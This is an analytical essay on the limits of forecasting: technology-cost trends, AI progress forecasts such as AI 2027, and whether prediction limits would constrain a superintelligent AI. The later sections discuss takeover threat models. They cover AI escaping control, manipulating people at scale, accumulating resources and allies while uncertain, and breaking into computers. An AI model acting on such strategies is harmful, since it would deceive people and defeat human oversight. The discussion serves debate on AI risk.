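| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 66.7 | 9.3 |

The typical error at ten years is about 3.2 times the error at two years. At ten years, uncertainty about the trend accounts for more than 60% of the variance. The full formula also multiplies the variance by (*m* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 3), because the forecaster must estimate *K* from the same short record. This factor doesn't affect the ratio of errors at different lead times.

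Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from each past year using only the previous five yearly changes. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction and so cancel less than independent shocks would. A version of the formula that allows for this matched the errors well. Forecasts also improved as the record grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, which suggests that the trends were fairly stable. There was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than predicted at lead times beyond 11 years.

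The test slightly favored the forecasting method because Farmer and Lafond used each product's whole record to decide whether it was getting cheaper, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Nuclear power, whose costs had risen, was among the 13 products they dropped. Still, experts had done badly on nuclear power too, underestimating its cost in the United States by a factor of about three for several decades.

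### Why this differs from chaos

Doubling the error that a user can tolerate roughly doubles the forecast horizon for technology costs, but extends it by only one doubling time in a chaotic system. For a cost forecast based on six yearly changes, the typical error reaches 5*K* after about 10 years and 10*K* after about 22. The error grows 3.2-fold between years two and ten and 1.8-fold between years ten and 20. If it grew exponentially at the earlier rate, it would grow 4.2-fold in the second period.

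Estimating the trend from 33 yearly changes instead of six also reduces the typical error at 20 years from 9.3*K* to 5.7*K*. More past data can't reduce it below 4.5*K*, because future shocks would cause that much error even if the trend were known perfectly.

These errors are in logarithms, so they are larger in money than they look. If *K* is 0.1, a forecast based on six yearly changes is typically off by a factor of about 1.7 at 10 years and 2.5 at 20.

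Skill can nevertheless rise with lead time. Farmer and Lafond estimated from 33 yearly changes up to 2013 that solar panels were getting about 10% cheaper each year, with a *K* of 0.15. If those figures are right and the baseline assumes no change in price, the formula gives the trend forecast a skill of 0.16 at one year, 0.51 at ten and 0.60 at 20. The forecast's error grows, but the baseline's grows faster because the baseline ignores the trend. A user who needs the price to within 20% would reach the horizon within two years, while one who only wants to know whether panels will be much cheaper could look decades ahead. Farmer and Lafond's own forecast, which allowed for correlated shocks, gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

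This advantage lasts only as long as the trend does. The method also needs several years of prices, so it can't forecast the cost of something nobody has made yet.

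## How far ahead AI progress can be forecast

Forecasts of AI progress usually concern benchmark scores, the date of a particular capability or the effects on society, and each is limited by a different kind of error. Forecasters can predict benchmark scores by extending the record of past scores, much as Farmer and Lafond extended records of falling costs. They have no such record for AI that replaces human AI researchers, because no AI has done that yet, so they must choose a trend that might lead there and guess how far it must continue. The effects on society also depend on decisions that companies, voters and governments have yet to make.

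| Target | Example | What forecasters can extend | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trend | The best score on a maths test next year | Past scores | A change in the rate of progress |
| Date of a capability | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | A trend that may lead there | An unknown threshold, and AI that speeds up AI research |
| Effects on society | Employment five years later | The effects of past technologies | Human responses, and conditions with no precedent |

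### Extending a trend

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI models. Its scores can't pass 100%, so they don't rise in a straight line even when progress is steady. Suppose one model scores 2% and its successor 4%. A forecaster who adds two points for each new model expects the eighth successor to score 18%. But if each new model doubles the ratio of right to wrong answers, the eighth successor will score 84%.

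The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) admits in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* to the same kind of mistake in forecasting the rate of progress. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. As with technology costs, a mistake about the trend adds the same amount of error every year.

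Trends are less useful for forecasting tasks that AI can't yet do at all. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives the example of a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table didn't include answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics. Someone who extrapolated from the abilities it listed would have predicted better versions of them and missed most of what AI could do by 2025.

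Erdil's alternative estimates how much computing it will take to find a learning method as good as the human brain's. Evolution found the brain's method with at most about 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit Erdil takes from thermodynamics. AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total by 2025. Erdil treats every power of ten between that total and evolution's limit as equally likely to be the amount needed. If developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a probability of 16 to 20%. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse method with more computing. This approach doesn't require a trend, but it gives a probability spread over decades.

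### How past forecasts turned out

The scored forecasts with the longest lead times come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discussed their forecasts, tried to persuade each other, and could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, so the scored forecasts had lead times of under three years.

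The table comes from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and shows the probabilities that each group gave to results that AI later achieved. The first three rows are benchmarks of competition mathematics, academic knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
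| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, the superforecasters especially. The four results are weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because they all depended on how fast language models improved. A forecaster who misjudged that would have missed all four. Both groups expected too much progress in making hydrogen from renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

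*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and another that continued the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. So relative to the trend, these forecasters had little or no skill even at lead times of under three years. The choice of questions somewhat favored the trend rule, because many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

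Forecasts for the following year or so were also too low. Todd joined the institute's expert panel, known as LEAP, in August 2025 and has compared some of its forecasts with the outcomes. One question was about the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes 80% of the time, and it is unrelated to a prediction horizon. Most of the panel expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

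Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, and predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026. By September the best score was 94%. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% a year before that date. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output and employment.

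The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, over a thousand AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's agents produced a computer-checked proof for one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, less than two years later.

Unresolved questions bias that comparison slightly against forecasters, because in 2026 we can score a forecast of 2054 only if AI reaches the milestone early. The same bias affects the Olympiad question, which asked for a year. It doesn't affect questions about a benchmark score on a fixed date, but forecasters mostly underestimated progress on those too.

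Famous people have often erred the other way, expecting progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of their predictions that attracted attention. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd thinks AI companies' leaders have been only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, so the two accounts are partly compatible.

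### How AI 2027 compares with events

The most detailed set of short-range predictions is Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes month by month how AI could automate AI research and become superintelligent in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. There, one of the team suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed, which would mean progress had about a four in five chance of being slower.

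*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two members of the group, scores the first nine months. For each numerical prediction, they divided the actual pace of progress by the predicted pace. Overall, progress on these was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they raised to about 75% in July after more data came in. Most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

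Individual measures differed widely from the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. By Todd's account, Anthropic's was around $65 billion in September 2026, when the scenario predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company.

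The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The group itself estimated that AI was speeding up software work by only 17% of the amount they had predicted. A member of the group replied that revenue, which also measures real use, had since passed the prediction. The objection has some force, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up research, and that was the prediction furthest behind.

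Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the score to adjust the scenario's dates. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the events it set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. They thought slower growth in computing and staff would push the dates back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, they again expected the first of those events in 2027. This change came from an unexpected acceleration, so neither of the constant-pace calculations could have predicted it.

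### When progress speeds up progress

AI companies use AI to develop better AI, so each improvement can help bring the next one sooner. Suppose some measure of capability now doubles in six months, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 6 months, 5.4 months, 4.9 months and so on. If *s* is the fraction by which each doubling shortens, infinitely many doublings fit into

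0.5 ÷ *s* years

which is five years when *s* is 10% and ten years when it is 5%. When *s* is zero, growth is exponential and capability never becomes infinite.

| Each doubling takes | Years to 5 doublings (32-fold) | Years to 10 (about 1,000-fold) | Years to 20 (about a million-fold) | Years to infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% longer | 2.8 | 6.3 | 16.5 | never |
| The same time | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 | never |
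| 5% less time | 2.3 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 10% less time | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5 |

After five doublings, the four cases differ by only about nine months, and ordinary measurement noise could easily hide which one we are in. After twenty, they differ by 12 years. The last column shows when the equation must fail, not a predicted event, because computing power and energy would run out before any real quantity became infinite. But a forecaster whose threshold is 20 doublings away has to choose a value of *s*, and past data may not be good enough to choose it well.

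The starting state matters surprisingly little here, unlike in chaotic systems, where an error in it ruins the forecast. If capability today were a thousand times lower but still doubled in six months, reaching a given level would take ten more doublings, but with *s* at 10% infinitely many would still fit into five years.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

One of the models behind *AI 2027* started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. It then calculated when the horizon would be long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the coding work of AI researchers far faster and more cheaply than they can. The forecasters put roughly 40% probability on exponential growth and a similar probability on growth in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. In the faster version, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5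 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

They disagreed about how long the horizon had to be. One forecaster chose tasks of a month and a half, and another chose tasks of ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, those thresholds are about 10 and 16 doublings away:

| Threshold | Exponential growth | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

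These figures leave out the model's other adjustments, including one for AI speeding up research. Changing the threshold moves the date by more than two years if growth is exponential, but by only eight months if doubling times shrink. The date therefore depends more on the assumption about growth than on the threshold.

A computational physicist who studied the code in 2025 objected that the forecasters had given little evidence for this kind of growth. Time horizons had recently been doubling faster, but that could have been a one-off gain or a move to a faster exponential trend. Many other curves also rise faster than an exponential. The original model treated the reduction as known exactly, fixing it at 10% in every simulation. Its forecast also depended strangely little on the starting horizon. Changing that from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still left the most likely arrival date in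 2026.

Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, accepted some of the criticisms and published a revised model that addressed several of them, partly by allowing for uncertainty in the reduction. He still disagreed with the critic about methods. The modellers could reasonably defend the infinite horizon, because they used the curve only up to their threshold and then switched to another method.

Over a year later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about how much faster than exponential the growth will be, so their predictions vary greatly. The modellers now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Uplift is closer to what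 they want to predict, but they still have to assume a growth curve and an end point.

The critic was right that the evidence didn't support a particular curve, and the faster progress since then doesn't change that. Exponential growth would also have been an assumption, and recent events make that assumption look less safe than it did in 2025. The episode also shows that this sort of forecast is hard to score. By early 2026, time horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on a graph the group had published with an error, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model itself.

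### How fast AI is improving now

Forecasters are also unsure how fast AI is progressing now, which is equivalent to initial-condition error. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (凤凰网, 2026), METR used an index that combines many tests and found that Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

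Suppose a capability requires another 30 points. It would be two years away at the old rate of about 15 points a year, and just over one year away at 29 points a year. At 1.1 times the old rate it would take about 22 months, and at 2.9 times about 8 months, assuming no further acceleration.

The cause of the speed-up matters even more. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Using that guess, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If that is right, better AI should bring further acceleration. If the speed-up instead came mostly from the company running more experiments on more computers, progress will keep accelerating only if the supply of computers grows ever faster.

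In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks extra computing for experiments probably matters about as much as AI assistance. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling that computing relative to its trend speeds up progress 1.24-fold. Progress speeds up about 1.6-fold if AI makes each researcher seven times faster, but only 1.10- to 1.12-fold if it makes them 1.3 times faster. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had reported that AI made them as much as 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made them even seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI, which seems implausible. OpenAI researchers' answers to a similar question imply that AI makes them about 1.3 times faster.

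OpenAI's question compared the newest AI with an older model rather than with no AI, so 1.3 is probably too low for the total effect. And a 1.24-fold gain from computing combined with a 1.11-fold gain from AI gives a speed-up of only about 1.4, below METR's main interval. Tadepalli also expects the true effect of AI to be larger than 1.3 implies. More data could narrow this disagreement, but Anthropic has that data, and METR's public report omits the detailed evidence for its explanation.

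### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters predicted several different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% before 2028 |
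| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI | Within two to three years |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | An intelligence explosion | 10–20% within three years |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Legg's figure is a provisional estimate that Digg reported in November 2026, and Hassabis's comes from Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Erdil's two forecasts are consistent with each other, because a median of 2040 allows a small chance of something much sooner.

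In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly over whether AI could keep improving AI research with a fixed supply of computers and data. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance of a feedback loop strong enough to produce an intelligence explosion within a few years. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence for that. In the doubling example, they would be disagreeing about *s* and how long it stays above zero.

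Tadepalli adds that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. They therefore give no reason to expect a short gap between the first two rows of the table. A company could automate AI research and still need years to collect data on other kinds of work, which would make the gap long.

### What the revisions imply

These forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder", a coding AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, was late 2029. Three months later it was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he gave even odds that AI able to replace the best AI researchers, a more advanced stage, would arrive before 2029. By November he and his colleagues all thought 2027 likely. Patel's forecast changed even faster. In *The avalanche that hit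 math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

Even a good forecast may need a large revision when the forecaster learns something new, but probability theory limits how often this should happen. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance, and their probabilities are always calibrated. The chance that they will later raise it to 60% is at most one in three. If they reached 60% more often than that, the event would happen more than 20% of the time, and the original figure would have been too low. In general, the chance of a rise from *p* to *q* is at most *p* ÷ *q*.

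Good forecasters should also revise in both directions, as Kokotajlo has. His dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. But in August, even the fastest version of the group's model had given a probability of less than 4% to the speed-up that the group inferred in November. Either something unlikely happened or the model's range was too narrow. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. Tadepalli suspects that people are updating too quickly and reacting more strongly to signs of acceleration than to evidence against it.

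The size of the revisions gives a rough idea of the prediction horizon. When an event seems two or three years away and its expected date moves by a year or more within months, the forecast can't reliably identify the year. The horizon for predicting the year in which AI research will be automated is therefore perhaps a year or two. None of these events had happened by November 2026, so this estimate is based on how much forecasts changed rather than how wrong they were, and the actual error could be larger.

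A forecaster who only needs to get the decade right can look further ahead. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with the trend in computer hardware, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. That could turn out to be close, 30 years after he predicted it. However, people made many forecasts of AI in the twentieth century, and we remember the ones that still look good. Erdil mentions that in 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked experts how much progress they had seen in 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away.

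Much of this limit is practical. The November revision came mainly from outsiders learning how fast one company's models had been improving over the past year. Publishing such figures regularly would remove that part of the error. Forecasters would still be uncertain how strongly AI will speed up its own development, and they may not be able to tell from the data until the acceleration is well under way.

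### Beyond superhuman AI

In 1993 the science fiction author Vernor Vinge argued that people will be unable to foresee events once machines are more intelligent than humans, because minds we can't match will be shaping them. He called this point the Singularity. He still gave a date range for the Singularity itself, between 2005 and 2030, as the economist Noah Smith recalls in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

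Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, breaks Vinge's argument into three steps. People build AI of at least human intelligence within 100 years (A), the AI rapidly makes itself far more intelligent (B), and this transforms the world beyond recognition (C). Since each step requires the one before,

probability of C = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if B)

Michael Nielsen, a physicist, thought a reasonable person could choose from 10 to 90% for each of the first two factors and from 20 to 90% for the third. The product ranges from 0.2% to 73%, so moderate uncertainty about each step produces a 365-fold range in the result. This estimate covers only whether the transformation happens.

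A common reply to Vinge, made by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky among others, uses chess. Someone who plays a much stronger opponent can't predict the opponent's moves, since anyone able to do so could play as well. But they can predict that the opponent will win. Chess ratings even put a number on it. If one player's rating is higher by *d* points, that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

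1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Under the Elo rating system, the stronger player's expected score is 91% with a lead of 400 points and 99% with a lead of 800. As the gap grows, the weaker player can be more confident of losing, but the moves remain just as hard to predict. Similarly, we can predict the temperature of a room without predicting the paths of its molecules.

The reply refutes the claim that we can predict nothing about a more intelligent agent, but it relies on our knowing, as we do in chess, that the opponent wants to win, what counts as winning, and that the rules won't change. Nobody knows with the same confidence what a superhuman AI would want. If we knew its goals, we could predict that it would probably achieve them where it could, but not how. If several such AIs had different goals, we would also need to know which was strongest. And knowing that an AI will get what it wants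 wouldn't help us much to predict wages, governments or daily life unless its goals concern them.

Forecasters can still make some claims about society without describing a superhuman AI's plans. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that predictions of a rapid transformation combine a view of AI's direction with one of its speed and scale. The direction is easier to predict, much as a trend can show that solar panels will get cheaper without showing their future price. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. So far, modest forecasts about jobs and economic output have been accurate, even as benchmark forecasts failed. But that record is weak evidence about what will happen if AI becomes able to replace most workers, because it comes from a period before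 AI could do so.

Disagreement about the long run is also hard to settle with short-run evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, forecasters' accuracy on questions whose answers were known was almost unrelated to their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. For a separate study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by then. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

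Like political forecasts, AI forecasts can change what they predict. Lifland and colleagues published theirs with a call to pause or slow AI development. If governments and companies agree, AI research may not be automated in 2027.

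## Whether limits on prediction limit a superintelligent AI

An AI of any ability would face the same error growth, missing data and abstraction errors as a human forecaster. How much these would hold it back depends on how close people already are to the limits of prediction, and on how far ahead the AI needs to predict to achieve its goals.

### Lawrence's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI could come to exceed human abilities in almost every field and escape human control. Neil Lawrence, who studies machine learning at Cambridge, replied in 2016 with an argument about prediction:

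1. Intelligent decisions need predictions, because an agent has to compare what its options would lead to.
2. Exact simulation costs too much, because complexity grows exponentially as the agent looks further ahead.
3. The agent must therefore use abstractions, and their errors accumulate with lead time.
4. Beyond some lead time these errors swamp the forecast, and more computing no longer helps.

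Lawrence concluded that intelligence must saturate, so that past a certain level more of it brings little benefit. He compared it with machine tools. Engineers long ago built machines that make parts more precisely than any person can, and used them to build better machines, but physics limits how precise a part can be.

He tended to agree with Bostrom that this ceiling lies far above present intelligence, and doubted only that the results would be unimaginable. He pointed out that computers already predict the weather far better than people do, and that nobody finds this hard to imagine. So even if the whole argument is right, an AI could still be far more capable than we are.

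The second step is too strong as a general rule, since the computation needed to simulate one future often grows much more slowly than exponentially. The third step's claim that abstractions cause errors is true, but the errors don't always accumulate, and a coarse model sometimes forecasts further ahead than a detailed one. The most important gap is in the first step, although it looks the safest. Making a decision requires forecasts only as far ahead as the next chance to change it, unless changing it later would be difficult.

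Lawrence also argued that a truly intelligent agent would respond to uncertainty by holding back, unlike the single-minded machines in Bostrom's book. Waiting is often wise when it brings new information and the delay does little harm. But Lawrence accepted that an agent with limited time must eventually act. An agent that is unsure about the future could also be dangerous while it waits, because it has a reason to collect money, computers and allies, which are useful in most futures.

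### Worries about the next thirty years

Bostrom was concerned with dangers 30 or more years away. Lawrence called these concerns implausible because forecasts that far ahead are so imprecise. He gave the example of Jules Verne, who in 1865 correctly imagined that Americans would be the first to reach the Moon, but had them fired there from an enormous gun.

The imprecision of forecasts is a reason to doubt any one detailed scenario, but a much weaker reason to doubt a broad class of them. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in 100 different ways, of which at most one can happen, and each has a 0.2% chance. Each is implausible, but the chance of a catastrophe is 20%. Similarly, someone could have been right that a gun couldn't send people to the Moon, but wrong to conclude that they would never get there.

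If nobody can foresee what AI will do in 30 years, nobody can be sure that it will be safe either. A forecaster with no useful information should fall back on the baseline, but there are no past cases of superintelligent AI from which to calculate one. The claim that the danger is implausible is also a long-range forecast, and it needs evidence as much as Bostrom's does.

Lawrence had a stronger argument that imprecision makes it hard to write regulations long in advance, because rules written for giant guns would be little use for rockets. The lead time has also shrunk since 2016. By late 2026, some forecasters expected AI to automate AI research within a year or so.

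### How close people are to the limits

Sotala (2017) accepts that prediction has limits, but argues that people may be far from them. He also says the limits don't imply that AI would take long to go from below human ability to above it. In forecasting tournaments, superforecasters could predict much further ahead than most people, which supports his first point.

Sotala also examines human expertise, much of which doesn't depend on long-range prediction. In one of his examples, a fire crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The lieutenant noticed that the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been and ordered everyone out, without knowing why. The floor collapsed just after they left, because the fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He needed to see only minutes ahead, and he saved the crew by recognising that something didn't fit. Sotala thinks AI could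 be substantially better than people at this sort of recognition and at mentally simulating what will happen next.

### The case from chaos

Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider the most extreme superintelligence, an AI with unlimited computing power and memory, constrained only by the laws of physics. They argue that even this AI would be little better than people at some tasks, either because people already do them almost perfectly, like playing noughts and crosses, or because neither people nor the AI could do them well, like predicting a pinball's path after a dozen bounces. They accept that it could do much better than people at many other tasks.

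Chaos may also make human behaviour partly unpredictable. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the typical Lyapunov time at less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the best possible copy would soon stop matching the original. An AI then couldn't test thousands of sentences on a simulated person to find one that works on the real person. AI Impacts also dismisses stories in which an AI makes a remark that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice in a later conversation, starting a chain of events that leads to a takeover.

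Chaos is a good reason to reject the long chain of events, but a much weaker reason to think people are hard to manipulate. Fraudsters can deceive people without predicting what their neurons will do. If a message fools one person in a hundred, the sender can fool about a hundred people by sending it to ten thousand, without knowing in advance which ones will believe it. AI Impacts accepts that some behaviour is predictable. It suggests looking at the most effective brainwashing people have achieved as a check, but had not yet done so. Heninger and Johnson also leave open how much the chaos in neurons affects the brain as a whole.

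*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, tries to measure how small the gains from extra ability would be. In a simple chaotic equation, making the starting measurement a million times more accurate extended the horizon from 49 steps to 74. The paper also covers chess, which is difficult because of the number of possible moves, not chaos. A chess program chose moves in 100 half-finished games, with a limit on how many positions it could examine. Once the limit was above about half a million positions, doubling it changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time.

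But the same paper estimates that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games. It adds that a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading. Small advantages also add up. Someone with a 52% chance of winning each even-money bet has about an 89% chance of being ahead after a thousand bets. So a superintelligence that forecast only slightly better than people could still beat them regularly if it competed often enough.

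### An AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that AI's advantage shrinks as plans get longer. They separate work that others can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, from strategies that nobody can judge until they have been tried. They expect AI to excel at the first kind. For the second, they argue, the world is too unpredictable for elaborate plans to do much better than simple rules of thumb.

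Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI with long-term goals would compete with people who have their own AI engineers and advisers, rather than with unaided people. They imagine two companies, one run by a person with AI staff and the other run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would have much of an advantage.

Their main evidence about people comes from Swedish men's army entrance tests. The table shows how many standard deviations above the average the men in each of several occupations scored.

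| Occupation | Average score above the mean |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% on tests of that ability. That doesn't follow if leaders also need other qualities. Suppose companies chose people in the top 0.1% on an equal mix of ten unrelated qualities, including this ability. Their average test score would be only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, even though more of the ability would still help each of them. AI Impacts makes a similar criticism, using charisma as its example of another quality.

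One pattern in the Swedish figures also doesn't fit the theory well. Chief executives of large companies scored higher than those of small ones, although Barak and Edelman count decisions that involve more people as longer-range. These men were also all within the human range, so we can't learn from them what happens far above it.

They also argue that AI is hard to train on long tasks. If an AI has a 10% chance of reaching a dead end at each step, only about 0.5% of its 50-step attempts will succeed, so it has few successes to learn from. This is a real obstacle to training AI on plans that take years, but it hasn't stopped AI from completing longer and longer tasks.

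Chess shows that a team of people and AI can lose its advantage over AI alone. Barak and Edelman mention that such teams used to beat chess programs. They add that nobody seems to have held a major tournament for these teams since programs improved sharply in the late 2010s, presumably because the human no longer added anything. Companies are much less predictable than chess, so human executives may stay useful for longer.

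AI Impacts thinks the argument shows that AI's advantage in long-range planning is smaller than we might expect, but not that it is close to zero. That seems right. An AI could also pursue a long-term goal through short tasks it excels at, such as breaking into computers. Barak and Edelman answer that people could use AI to make their computers much more secure. Who is right then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, which has little to do with prediction horizons.

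### Steering instead of predicting

Skilled pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, let it settle, and aim at a ramp that scores points and brings the ball back, instead of trying to predict a dozen bounces. Chaos therefore doesn't limit a player's score the way it limits forecasts of a ball that nobody touches. AI Impacts accepts this, and says an AI could beat people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the table.

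An agent can sometimes control a chaotic system that it can't avoid. In 1990, the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to do this with very small adjustments. A chaotic system contains many repeating cycles, but they are unstable, so the system follows one for a while and then drifts away. The controller waits until the system comes near a chosen cycle, then adjusts one of the system's parameters at each step to push it back toward that cycle.

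The fish pond whose density the Freshman failed to forecast illustrates the idea. Under the rule *y* = 4*x*(1 − *x*), a density of exactly 0.75 stays at 0.75, but any small departure from it doubles each week and alternates between above and below 0.75. If a manager can measure the density to within 0.001, an error of that size would ruin a forecast in about nine weeks.

The same manager can control the pond indefinitely by adding or removing, each week, up to 1% of the fish the pond can hold. The manager waits until the density comes within 0.01 of 0.75, which takes about 68 weeks on average, and then corrects it to 0.75. The correction misses by at most 0.001, and the error grows to about 0.002 by the following week, when the manager corrects it again. Even if the pond follows the slightly different rule that made the Freshman's eight-week forecasts useless, the density stays within 0.006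 of 0.75.

In general, suppose an agent measures a system with error ε and corrects it every τ units of time. The error grows to about ε × e^(λτ) between corrections, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. To keep it below a tolerance Δ, the agent needs

τ < (1/λ) × ln(Δ ÷ ε)

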